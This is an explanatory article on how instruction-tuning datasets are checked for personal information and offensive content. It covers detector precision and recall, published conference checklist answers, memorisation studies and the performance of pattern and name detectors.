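# Checking instruction-tuning datasets for personal information and offensive content, and what a search that finds nothing can show

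## What are these checks looking for, and where do they look?

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests paired with answers, which developers use to teach a language model to follow instructions. The model has already gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. A model with only pretraining often just continues the text it is given. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that was asked to translate "The dog runs" into French and instead wrote "The dog runs after the cat". Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on thousands of requests with suitable answers.

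Many of these datasets are public. People who publish or reuse one often have to declare, on a conference checklist for example, whether they checked it for identifiable individuals and offensive material. A common reply is that a search found none. To judge that reply, a reader has to know something about what the records look like and what the search involved.

One record that Wei and colleagues print begins with a short paragraph about a German singer. It includes his full name, date of birth, city of birth, and the remark that a television jury gave him universally negative reviews. The model is asked whether it can conclude from the paragraph that people on television highly disliked him. The options are yes, no and impossible to say, and the answer supplied for training is "Yes". The record is meant to teach inference from a passage, but it also trains the model to agree that a named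 living man was widely disliked. Nobody would call it harassment, and a word list would not flag it, but a check for "anything that names a person" should flag it.

### Where the records come from

*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 129 public datasets and sorts their origins into human writing, model generation and derivation from older datasets. It counts chat logs as human writing. Here they need their own category, because people wrote them to get something done rather than to fill a dataset.

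The software company Databricks had the Dolly dataset written to order, recruiting 5,000 of its employees to help produce 15,000 pairs of requests and answers, as Willison reports in *Free Dolly*. In the dataset card, the page that describes a dataset's origin and known problems, Databricks (2023) says that the data include some text from Wikipedia and, to its knowledge, no private person's identifiers. That statement doesn't cover public figures, whom Wikipedia often names. For OpenAssistant, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that contributors labelled messages containing personal information, hate speech or sexual content, and that human moderators then reviewed the labelled messages. The researchers concede that unsafe content may remain. People who know that strangers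 will read their writing have a reason to leave out their own secrets, so the likelier problems are details about other people, copied text and pranks.

Wei and colleagues built FLAN by rewriting 62 older language datasets as instructions. They wrote ten templates for each dataset and inserted the existing examples, so FLAN inherited whatever the older data contained. Checking it therefore means looking into the origins of all 62 datasets. One is Sentiment140, a set of Twitter posts. Another is AESLC, a dataset for generating email subject lines. *This Email Could Save Your Life* (2019) describes how AESLC was drawn from the mailboxes of about 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. The messages include personal as well as business mail. AESLC drops the sender and recipient fields and keeps only the subject and body, but the body can still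 include a name in the greeting or a phone number under the signature.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the 52,002 records in Stanford's Alpaca dataset, so they don't include anything users confided to a chatbot. They can still contain facts about real people that text-davinci-003 picked up in pretraining, or an invented person who happens to share a real person's name and town. They can also reproduce its biases. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) lists toxicity and stereotypes among the known failings of the model trained on these records.

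Real chats are the richest source of both kinds of material. ShareGPT holds conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and it supplied the training data for Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to the collection and release of their chats. They gathered just over a million conversations and ran automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations with 25 models from a free website whose terms of use covered release. They report making their best efforts to remove conversations with personal information, and they kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them. Consent to the release of a chat covers only the person typing, not the colleague, patient or former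 partner whom that person describes. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, and later audits of both collections found more.

Zhao and colleagues measured how the amount of offensive material differs between datasets of different origins. They ran OpenAI's Moderation service, a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent and similar text, over six datasets. It flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 0.53% in OpenAssistant, 0.16% in ShareGPT, 0.01% in Alpaca and 0.00% in Dolly. ShareGPT's rate is low for a chat collection, presumably because people choose which conversations to share.

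The Dolly figure means that the classifier flagged nothing, because a single flagged request among the 15,011 records would have rounded up to 0.01%. But that classifier is known to miss toxic text. When Zhao and colleagues added a second classifier, Detoxify, on WildChat, the share of user turns flagged by at least one of the two rose from 6.05% to 10.46%, and a manual check suggested that most of the turns flagged by only one classifier really were toxic.

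### What counts as a find, and what counts as a miss

Personal information is anything that names a person or can be linked to one. Many sources call it PII, for "personally identifiable information". *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) uses "personal information" instead because it covers the American definition of PII, the UN definition of personal data and other countries' versions.

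A direct identifier, such as a passport number, email address or full name, points to one person by itself. A common name does so less reliably, but checkers usually treat it as a direct identifier too. An indirect identifier points to one person only in combination with other details. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) give date of birth and place of birth as examples in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. A person's job, town and current project are also indirect identifiers. Direct identifiers often have a recognisable format that software can search for, while indirect ones look like ordinary prose. Whether three harmless details together identify someone depends on how many other people share them, which the record does not show.

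Offensive content is text likely to insult, threaten or distress, such as slurs, harassment or explicit sexual material. The category is so broad that two people checking for it can be looking for different things. In WildChat, 88.51% of the user turns that Moderation flagged were sexual, so a reader who took "offensive" to mean racial abuse would misunderstand what that dataset contains.

A detector is any procedure that flags records as containing the material sought. It may be a word list, a pattern, a trained model or a human being reading. Two measures describe its quality. Precision is the share of flagged records that really contain the material, and recall is the share of the records containing it that the detector flags. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 records, 100 of which contain personal information:

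| | Contains personal information | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,880 | 9,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

Precision takes much less work to measure than recall. For precision, somebody reads the 80 flagged records and counts the real cases. For recall, somebody has to find out how many real cases are among the 9,920 records that the detector passed, where they occur about once in every 248 records. Subramani and colleagues built their own detectors for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), but measured only precision. They explain that measuring recall would require a large pool of annotators to read whole documents, and that showing them those documents would itself expose the personal information.

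That is a fair reason, but it leaves out recall, the share of the target content in a dataset that a detector flags. A clean result depends on recall because, when a detector flags nothing, its precision on that dataset is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Three searches under one name

"We searched and found nothing" can describe three quite different activities.

One way to check is to run a detector over the dataset's own text. For example, a check could search the message bodies of AESLC for email addresses. This method can cover every record, but it misses whatever the detector fails to recognise.

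Another check is to search the web for the dataset's name with a word like "privacy" or "toxic" and read what others have published about it, without reading any of the records. For WildChat, this search leads to *Trust No Bot*, whose findings went to WildChat's maintainers before publication. If nobody has audited a dataset, the search will find no audit reports, whatever the records contain.

A checker can also search the web for the people the records describe. The checker starts from a detail in a record, such as an odd turn of phrase or a profession in a small town, and tries to find a name. This is attempted re-identification, which means linking a record without names to the person it is about. The result applies only to the records the checker tried, and it depends on the checker's skill and patience.

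The result of one of these searches is weak evidence of what the others would find. A dataset can contain many phone numbers without anyone having criticised it. It can also pass every pattern search and still contain a medical history from which a neighbour would immediately recognise the person.

### Why it matters what is in there

These checks matter because anyone can download a public dataset and read it, and a model trained on the records may repeat them to people who have never seen the dataset.

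Subramani and colleagues measured such repetition for pretraining data. They ran their detectors over the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), checked a sample of the detections by hand and kept 483 verified items. For each item, they gave models from the Pythia family, which had been trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and let them continue it, choosing the most likely token at each step. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Email addresses were reproduced most often, at 19.63% for the largest model, compared with 3.28% for phone numbers without a country code.

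They also scored partial matches as 1 − d/n, where n is the length of the true item and d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's output into it. With only ten tokens of preceding text, the largest model still averaged 0.34. A common email provider's domain could account for a third of the characters in an address, so this score is less alarming than it looks.

The exact-match figures are more reliable, but they have limits. All 483 items are ones a pattern detector could catch, so they don't include names or life stories. Every Pythia model was trained on the Pile, so comparing model sizes can't distinguish memorization from good guessing, because an email address is much easier to guess from a person's name and their employer's web domain. The study also covers pretraining data and a model family from 2023, not instruction tuning.

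Newer work on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, accounts for guessing by testing the same model before and after. Furukawa and Oprea took medical and legal questions from Reddit, invented users with names, addresses and birth dates, and extended each question into a conversation in which the assistant uses those details, for example to edit an email to a doctor. They then tried to recover a user's email address from the name alone. For the medical data, the right address was among the top 50 candidates in 15.85% of attempts on a tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, against 7.88% before tuning. The untuned model had not been trained on these invented users, so its 7.88% came from guessing, and tuning added the other eight points or so. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash went from 5.45% to 13.18% in a similar test. Dates of birth remained almost impossible to recover.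 The attack needs access to the model's token probabilities, and fifty candidates is a generous allowance, but the datasets were small and the personal details in them were incidental to the task.

Where in the record a detail stands probably matters too. Standard instruction tuning minimises

L = −log f(r | c, i),

where f is the probability that the model gives to the response r after the instruction i and any earlier context c. Only the response counts towards the loss. Furukawa and Oprea put their invented details into the responses for this reason. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the opposite case, with names that appeared only in the inputs, using German hospital discharge summaries among other data. On the strict test, where the model's likeliest continuation had to be the right name,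 a Llama model with 1 billion parameters succeeded once before tuning and once after. On a much looser test, which supplied the first letter and accepted any name from the dataset, matches rose from 9,638 to 11,754 for that model and from 9,112 to 13,920 for a 3-billion-parameter one, but fell from 8,379 to 7,564 at 8 billion. Names in requests can leave a trace, then, though this is weaker evidence than there is for names in answers.

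Models can also output whole training examples. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily reproduce data from instruction tuning and later training stages, and that counting only near-identical strings would have understated the amount at least tenfold. The study looked for useful training data of every kind, such as mathematics and long-context reasoning, and gives no rate for personal details.

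Personal information can be removed after a dataset is published. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) describes several rounds of deletions from the Enron emails at employees' request, and according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), WildChat's makers also redact data when users ask. But a deletion does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, datasets they have converted into instructions, or models they have trained.

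## What do researchers say they have checked?

Many public statements about what a dataset contains are answers to one question on a checklist about responsible research. Everyone who submits a paper to ACL Rolling Review fills in this checklist. ACL Rolling Review is the peer-review service for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where much research on language models appears. The question, B4, is whether the authors discussed how they checked the data they collected or used for offensive content and for anything that "names or uniquely identifies individual people", and how they protected or anonymised it.

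The guidance tells authors to explain how they checked, for example with a script or by hand on a sample. They should also explain how they removed names, phone and credit card numbers, addresses and user names, whether by deleting records, replacing the details or hashing them, which means converting each one into a code that is hard to convert back. Authors who hold personal data should state the standards they follow when storing and processing it. Even after a name is deleted, someone may be able to identify the speaker by pasting a distinctive sentence into a search engine and finding the original post. If so, authors should discuss what harm could come from misuse of the data and how to reduce it.

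Authors can follow all of this guidance and still reveal little about what is in the data, because they don't have to report the sample size, the number of finds or any estimate of what the script missed. Someone who skimmed 20 records can answer "yes" as truthfully as someone who read 2,000. The examples of identifying information are also all direct identifiers, so a script written from that list would not look for indirect ones.

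ACL Rolling Review describes question B4 as a way to encourage discussion, and notes that offensive content is sometimes the subject of a study. Authors may answer "no" without risking rejection if they give a reason. Editors can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to give reasons or point to the relevant sections.

### What 3,214 published checklists contain

Before 2025, conferences did not usually publish these answers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would include them, starting with EMNLP 2025, one of the field's main conferences. The organisers hoped that authors would think harder about answers that everyone could read. The practice continued in 2026, when Lee, Yu and colleagues published their answers alongside an ACL paper as *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026).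 The published form has symbols for "yes", "no", "not applicable" and a box left blank.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists of all 3,214 papers in the two largest parts of EMNLP 2025, the main track and the Findings track, which takes papers with a narrower contribution. They first tried to extract the answers with a program that converts PDF files to structured text, but it misread tick boxes and lost some of the justifications, and was about 75% accurate on 30 papers. In the final version, a language model took the justifications from the converted text and the ticks from an image of the page. The researchers compared the output for 71 papers with the original files by hand and found three errors in 2,911 items. That is 41 items per checklist, which matches 23 answers plus a justification for each of the 18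 questions that allow one.

The totals for all questions look like this:

| | Main track | Findings track |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 1,809 | 1,405 |
| Answers | 41,607 | 32,315 |
| "Yes" | 57.8% | 55.5% |
| "No" | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| "Not applicable" | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| "No" justifications that were brief or empty | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Checklists with at least one contradiction | 15.5% | 18.1% |

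B4 is one of six questions about data, code and models. The other five concern citations, licences, intended use, documentation and basic statistics. In the main track, B4 had the lowest share of "yes" answers of the six. Jinnath and Zhao also report that it had the highest rate of "not applicable" of all "checklist components". It isn't clear whether that comparison includes the questions about human participants, which many papers can skip because their studies had none.

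Jinnath and Zhao explain these counts with what they say is a guess. They suggest that most experiments may not involve private data, or that researchers who use public datasets may feel the subject doesn't belong in a technical paper. They also wonder whether the form does too little to make people think about it. They didn't interview authors or look at the datasets behind the "not applicable" answers, and they acknowledge that these answers could come from people whose data needed no anonymising or from people who never looked.

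Authors may also choose "not applicable" because it is the only answer that requires no justification, since "yes" calls for a section number and "no" for a reason. That answer is hard to reconcile with the wording of B4 if a paper used any text, because the question covers data the authors used as well as data they collected.

Jinnath and Zhao also found that when authors answered "yes" to B4, they seldom pointed to a section that they had cited for another question. Authors may treat privacy separately from the rest of the work, or the overlap may be low because the figures are counts of papers and few authors answered "yes" to B4.

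The 44.9% in the table refers to 2,074 "no" answers that needed a justification. Authors wrote ten words or fewer in 721 cases and nothing in 213. These figures cover every question with a justification box, so they don't give a separate rate for B4. However, fewer than 75% of the justifications for each question were adequate, so more than a quarter fell short on B4.

"Adequate" here means longer than ten words, which Jinnath and Zhao concede is a crude test. Their appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but at eight words it would count as brief. For B4, the short answer "All texts are nineteenth-century novels" would be better than a paragraph about the importance of privacy. The empty boxes are stronger evidence because they contain no explanation at all.

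### How far can a "yes" be trusted?

The "yes" answers matter more to anyone who wants to know whether a check took place, but nobody has tested them for B4. Jinnath and Zhao linked most of the "yes" answers across the checklist to the sections that the authors cited, but did not have time to assess whether those sections answer the questions. They did come across some that don't. For example, some authors answered the question about the risks of their work by citing a limitations section that covers only technical matters.

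*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) cites a similar test of a simpler claim, whether submissions to NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference, came with their code. Authors reported that 38.8% did, but the figure dropped to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. A reviewer can test a claim about code by following a link, but nobody can do the same for a claim that somebody read a sample of records last spring, so there is no particular reason to expect B4 answers to be more accurate.

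Carelessness probably explains part of this. Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 responses to an older ACL reproducibility checklist and found that papers with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, but papers with "yes" to everything fell below this trend. They suspect that some of these papers' authors ticked every box to get through the form. In the EMNLP 2025 main track, 171 authors or groups of authors (9.5%) answered that they had not used or created any data, code or models, then answered "yes" to a question about the ones they had used or created. *ConfReady* (2025) introduces software that helps authors with such checklists, partly in response to earlier evidence that the answers don't always match the papers. Answers that match the paper better would make it easier to review, but the software can't establish whether a check described in the paper took place.

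### Four statements compared

The statements themselves vary a great deal in how much a reader could confirm.

*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) describes MRBench, a benchmark that tests how language models play characters and draws on fiction and older role-playing benchmarks. Its makers searched for email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and strings that resemble postal addresses, and excluded every case they flagged. They checked for offensive content with keywords and manual spot checks, and dropped instances with overt slurs or explicit harassment "when encountered". They call the screening for personal information "lightweight", and say the anonymisation in their tests is meant to stop models from taking shortcuts by recognising a character, not to protect privacy.

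This statement is modest and fairly informative. A reader learns which kinds of string the makers looked for and could run similar patterns over the data. But that search should find nothing, because the makers have already removed whatever such patterns match. It would confirm the removal without showing what the patterns missed. The statement also leaves out the keyword list, how many instances someone read and how many were excluded. This hardly matters for passages from novels, as the people in them are mostly invented. The older benchmarks deserve more attention, because their contents depend on where their own makers got the text.

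*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025), which presents a training method that turns pairs of better and worse answers into multiple-choice questions, comes with a much longer statement. The researchers say they used regular expressions (patterns that match text of a given form) to find email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, user names and ID numbers, and a named-entity recogniser (a model that marks names in text) to find people and locations. They also report spot-checking a random sample by hand, masking or removing direct identifiers, and logging the number and types of redactions. For offensive content, they say they used word lists, toxicity classifiers with "conservative thresholds", and manual review of borderline cases.

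However, the third version of the paper still has a note to "specify tool/version if applicable" where it should name the classifiers. Nearby details are also unfinished. The licence for the models is given as a choice between Apache, MIT and a custom one, and the intended use of the released material is a list of suggestions beginning with "e.g.". Evidently, somebody did not finish filling in a template.

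This means a reader can't tell which of the steps describe this project and which came with the template, though it doesn't prove that the researchers skipped the screening. The statement gives no sample size and none of the redaction counts that the researchers say they keep. Elsewhere in the paper they write that they "ensured that no personal or sensitive data was gathered or analyzed", which is a stronger claim than the listed methods could support even if the researchers had used all of them. The MRBench statement is easier to believe, although it is shorter and cruder.

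Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, do not vouch for the public datasets they surveyed. They warn that several, including ShareGPT90K and OpenAssistant, come from real user interactions and may contain identifying information or offensive content. They say their work is not a full content audit, and that anyone who downloads the raw data should screen it for the intended use. They publish labels, statistics and code, but not users' raw prompts. Readers can check nearly all of this against what they released. But readers learn almost nothing about these particular datasets from the warning, because any large collection of chats may contain such material.

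Jinnath and Zhao released the checklists together with the papers, so they had to describe a dataset of their own. They reason from the origin of the material and report no search. Their files leave out authors' names. They acknowledge that anyone could recover the names from the titles, but consider the risk limited because the papers are already public. This directly addresses the checklist's point about people who remain identifiable via search, and a reader can test it in a minute. Their reasoning is weaker when they state that the dataset has no sensitive personal information beyond ordinary publication metadata, because papers in this field often print examples from datasets, such as the record about a German singer in the FLAN paper. Only a search of the full texts could show how many of the 3,214 papers do so.

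The researchers did not estimate recall in any of these four cases. They also did not report how many records a person had read, although reporting that number would have taken one line.

### Relying on someone else's check

Most people who train models on public datasets did not create them, and they often leave questions about the contents to the publisher. For example, *Extending RLVR* uses public datasets and states that the original dataset agreements govern consent for anything people contributed. It adds that converting the data to multiple-choice form introduces no new personal information. That seems right, but the conversion also doesn't remove personal information already in the data.

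Relying on the publisher's check is sensible up to a point. Screening a million conversations is expensive, and if every user of a dataset repeated the manual part, many more strangers would read the personal details in it. One careful check by the publisher would be better than many hasty ones by users, provided the publisher describes it well enough for others to judge.

But the publisher may be relying on users to check the data. Zhang and colleagues tell people who download the raw data to screen it themselves. If those people then write only that they used an established public dataset under its licence, it is possible that nobody has searched the records. Someone who reads only the later papers would have no way to tell.

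Even when the publisher did run a check, repetition can make it look stronger than it is. Suppose a publisher's script recognises American phone numbers but not Turkish ones, and fifty research groups state that the dataset has been screened. All fifty are relying on the same search, so they are all wrong about the Turkish numbers and don't count as independent confirmations.

People can also overstate a claim when they repeat it. Databricks limited its assurance about Dolly to private persons and to its own knowledge. An author who summarises this as "Dolly contains no personal information" drops both qualifications without checking any records. A check on one dataset also doesn't cover its combination with another, because a town in the first and a profession in the second may together identify someone whom neither would identify alone.

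### What the law asks developers to disclose

California's AB 2013, whose duties began on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data online, whether or not they created the data. The law covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so it applies to instruction-tuning datasets. Among other things, developers must disclose whether the datasets include personal information, and whether and why they cleaned or otherwise modified the data. They don't have to explain how they searched or how much their search would miss. The law also uses the definition of personal information in California's consumer privacy law, which excludes publicly available information. A developer could therefore lawfully report that a dataset includes no personal information even if it contains thousands of real names from public web pages.

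In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers list the main public datasets they used, describe the material they collected from the web and their measures for removing illegal content, and state whether they trained on users' interactions with their services. Someone who suspects that their conversation is in a particular chat collection can learn from the summary that a model was trained on that collection. The summary does not have to include the results of any search of the collection for personal information.

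## How well do pattern searches and name detectors find personal information?

Most detectors for personal information belong to one of four groups. In order of cost, they are regular expressions, regular expressions with added rules, named-entity recognisers, and language models with a prompt that asks them to list personal details. An invented record shows how the results differ. A user asks a chatbot to make this email friendlier:

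> Hi Tom, the scanner wants driver 10.4.0.163 again (ticket 2125550187). Ring me on 412-555-0142, or try my sister skye on 07700 900417. I start chemo on Monday, and as the island's only midwife I can't just vanish like Sherlock Holmes. Rachel Imrie, r.imrie@example.com

A careful human reader would mark Rachel Imrie's full name, email address and phone number, the first names Tom and skye, and skye's British phone number. They would also mark the chemotherapy and the job, because the only midwife on an island is easy to identify. The driver version and the ticket number are not personal information, and Sherlock Holmes is not a real person.

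### Regular expressions

A regular expression for American phone numbers matches three digits, three more and then four, with optional punctuation between the groups. In this record, it finds 412-555-0142. It also flags the ticket number, because that has ten digits, and misses 07700 900417, because British numbers have a different format. An email pattern finds the email address. A pattern for IP addresses, which matches four numbers up to 255 separated by dots, mistakenly flags the driver version. None of these patterns can find names or the mentions of the chemotherapy and the midwife.

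Pattern searches are very cheap to run. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched C4, a collection of 365 million web documents, for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The search took under 25 minutes on one large machine and cost an estimated $3.90.

They ran the same patterns on nine other collections and read up to 100 matches of each type in each collection. Precision depended heavily on the kind of text. In RedPajama, a broad mix of mostly web text, 94% of the phone-number matches were correct, compared with only 9% in The Stack, which holds program code. Code is full of long numbers, and even email patterns produce false matches on it, such as "remirror/ui@0.7.3", the name and version of a software package. Many instruction-tuning datasets include programming questions, so precision measured on ordinary web pages is a poor guide to them.

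### Regular expressions with added rules

Subramani and colleagues tried to remove such false matches with a set of detectors they call R&R, for "regexes and rules". They made the earlier phone pattern stricter, and it now rejects a match if another digit follows it, but they broadened the email pattern to accept more kinds of user name. They also added a pattern for IPv6, a newer and longer form of IP address. A set of rules then tests each match. For phone numbers, the rules check that the area code exists, discard placeholders such as 1234567890, and search the 20 characters before the match for words such as "ticket", "receipt" and "isbn".

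In the invented record, these rules would correctly drop the ticket number but keep the driver version, because neither "driver" nor "version" is on the list of words. They would also drop a real phone number after the words "About my case, call", because "case" is on the list.

Subramani and colleagues compared the two sets of detectors by running both over the whole Pile and checking 1,750 detections by hand, 250 for each type of information from each set. R&R was more precise in 17 of 20 comparisons across types of information and kinds of source text. The improvement was statistically significant for email addresses and phone numbers but not for IP addresses. For phone numbers, R&R's precision averaged 0.3, while the older detector's was close to zero.

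R&R still produced many false alarms. It flagged 1,275,862 phone numbers without a country code in the Pile, but the researchers expect only 278,332, about 22%, to be real. One false match was 2147483647, which starts with a Dallas area code (214) but is the largest value that a common type of computer integer can hold.

Elazar and colleagues had made their own estimates for the Pile, which can be set beside the newer ones:

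| | Flags, Elazar and colleagues | Expected real | Flags, Subramani and colleagues | Expected real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 46,238,019 | 19,882,348 | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 |
| IP addresses | 8,497,489 | 4,078,795 | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 |
| Phone numbers | 58,492,049 | 38,019,832 | 1,275,862 | 278,332 |

The two studies roughly agree about email and IP addresses, but their estimates for phone numbers differ by a factor of about 137. Elazar and colleagues judged 65% of their detector's phone number matches in the Pile to be correct, whereas Subramani and colleagues found that almost none of the same detector's matches were correct. The two groups sampled differently and may have had different standards for accepting a ten-digit number as a phone number.

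The disagreement matters because R&R flags 98% fewer phone numbers than the older detector. If the Pile contains 38 million phone numbers, the new rules discard nearly all of them, and recall is below 1%. If the older estimate was far too high, they may discard very few real ones. R&R's precision can't show which is true, because it is calculated only from the matches the rules keep.

### Why researchers rarely measure recall

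Neither study measured recall. Elazar and colleagues call it "challenging to estimate" for this kind of search, and Subramani and colleagues ruled out measuring it because of the labour and the loss of privacy involved.

The Pile has about 211 million documents. If R&R misses as many phone numbers as the 278,332 it correctly finds, the missed numbers would turn up about once in every 760 documents. Annotators would have to read about 38,000 documents to find just 50 of them, or more than 50 million tokens at the Pile's average document length.

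The more text annotators read to evaluate a detector, the more they intrude on people's privacy. They can measure precision by reading only the flagged strings and a little text around each one, but to measure recall they have to read whole documents, including any details about illnesses and family quarrels. Most of those documents will contain nothing the detector missed.

Most instruction-tuning datasets are far smaller than the Pile, and checking a random sample of the unflagged records can give a rough estimate of what a detector missed. More often, researchers write synthetic test documents containing invented names and numbers, so they know where every item is and can calculate recall without exposing anyone. Most of the recall figures below come from these tests.

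### Named-entity recognisers

A named-entity recogniser is trained on text in which people have marked the names. It uses clues such as capital letters and neighbouring words to label names of people, places and organisations in new text. In the invented record, it would probably find Rachel Imrie and Tom. It might miss "skye", which has no capital letter, or label it as a place, since Skye is also a Scottish island. It would probably flag Sherlock Holmes as a person. It would not flag the chemotherapy or the midwife, because neither is a name.

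Microsoft's Presidio is a free tool that combines a recogniser of this kind with regular expressions. WildChat's makers used it, and later audits found personal details it had missed. Stantchev (2026) explains in *Hardening x402* that Presidio returns a type, a position and a confidence score for each item it finds. The scores are weights chosen by the tool's developers or supplied by the recogniser, not probabilities, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that a match has an 85% chance of being right. In Stantchev's test, raising the minimum score from 0.3 to 0.7 hardly changed the results.

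Subramani and colleagues rejected Presidio as too slow for pretraining data, but it is fast enough for instruction-tuning datasets. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) timed several designs on an ordinary workstation. For a document of about 500 characters, patterns took a median of 0.20 milliseconds and Presidio 37.59. At that speed, Presidio would need about ten and a half hours for a million documents of that length. Real conversations are longer, but the job would still take days rather than months.

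It is harder to say whether Presidio finds enough, because its measured recall ranges from 23% to 100%. Yashwant and colleagues tested it on synthetic résumés, and Stantchev tested it on synthetic payment records. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) used text from maths tutoring. Pilán, Lison and colleagues marked up real judgments of the European Court of Human Rights by hand for *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022). Vats, Agrawal and colleagues generated test records in 25 languages for *REDACT* (2026).

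| Test | Text | What the figure covers | Presidio's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yashwant and colleagues | Synthetic résumés | All planted values | 100% |
| *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* | Maths tutoring | All personal information | 75–78% |
| Stantchev | Synthetic payment records | Names of people | 55% |
| Pilán and colleagues | Court judgments | Direct identifiers | 46% |
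| Vats and colleagues | Synthetic records, 25 languages | Items of 51 types, written in full | 23% |

The perfect score comes from the easiest test, for which Yashwant and colleagues generated 100 résumés with nine planted values each. Presidio found all 900 values, as did two faster designs that combine a name recogniser with patterns. Regular expressions alone found 800 (88.9%), missing only the referee's name in each résumé.

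The 88.9% figure overstates how well patterns would work on a public dataset. Each document began with a line that gave the applicant's name, and all the designs searched the rest of the text for that name. Somebody checking a public dataset has no such line. Without it, patterns would have caught only six of the nine values in each résumé, or two-thirds.

The researchers also helped Presidio by adding patterns for street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth, which its built-in recognisers did not cover in the form they needed. The 100 referees' names came from a list of only five, so we can learn little from the test about detecting unusual names. Yashwant and colleagues warn against treating 100% as a general result, and expect every design to miss some items in messy real text.

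Stantchev's test was harder because of where the names appeared. He planted 875 items in 2,000 records, each made up of a web address, a description and a reason for payment. Patterns found every email address, bank account number, card number and social security number, but they found no names because no pattern covered them. Presidio found 55.1% of the names. It recognised "John Smith" in a sentence but did badly with "john-smith" in a web address, "J.Smith", "Garcia, Maria" and "Aisha" on its own, where it had little grammatical context to use. People also paste links, file names and tables into chats, so the same problem is likely to arise there.

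Presidio's most serious failure in the court judgments was on direct identifiers. It found only 46% of them, compared with 71% of all identifying details, mainly because it missed every case number. Anyone can use a case number to look up the person who brought the case. A general-purpose recogniser found 94% of direct identifiers because it happened to mark long numbers as a category of their own, but more than half of what it marked did not need hiding.

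These results are from 2022 and used an old version of Presidio. The scoring was also strict, since a tool got credit for an item only if it masked every mention of it. But newer software does not by itself solve the problem with case numbers. Many kinds of document have their own direct identifiers, and a general tool may have no category for them. When Pilán and colleagues trained a model on other judgments from the same court, it found all the direct identifiers in the test set, but it had more trouble with details that have no fixed form, such as a person's job or background.

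Vats and colleagues reported the lowest figure partly because they looked for 51 types of personal information, including names, religion, allergies and job titles. Presidio does not try to find many of these. *CAPID* (2026), which tested detectors on questions and answers, also attributes Presidio's weak recall to its narrow set of categories. The 23% is therefore roughly the share of this broad range of information that Presidio finds, and can't be read as the share of names it finds.

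Presidio can also flag far too much. On the maths tutoring text, its precision was only 23–25%, because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a test in which about half of the items Presidio flagged as dates of birth were other dates. Instruction-tuning datasets contain many sums and dates, and a reviewer who faces thousands of false alarms may stop checking the flagged items carefully.

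### Why good scores on short documents do not carry over to chats

A detector is more likely to miss a mention of a name in a longer text, because the name may appear more often, and one missed mention is enough to reveal it. A 500-character résumé may name a referee once, while a long conversation may name the same colleague ten times. If a detector catches each mention with a probability of 95%, and its misses are independent, it catches all ten only about 60% of the time.

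Synthetic documents also tend to label the personal information they contain. In the résumés, "DOB" preceded each date of birth, and the pattern that found the dates relied on that label. A chat user is more likely to write "I turned 40 last Tuesday". A test's designer can plant only the forms they have thought of, and a detector written by the same person will probably cover those forms.

Résumés and chats also differ in how much personal information they contain. Every résumé in the test held nine items, so a detector that flagged every document would have been right every time. Many chats contain none, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false flags in a million such chats.

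*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) notes that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a great deal of harmless text. It therefore compares detectors only after adjusting each one to the same false-alarm rate of 0.1% on 100,000 WildChat conversations. This makes the comparison more realistic for false alarms, but the recall figures still come from separate benchmarks, so they do not show how much personal information the detectors would miss in WildChat itself.

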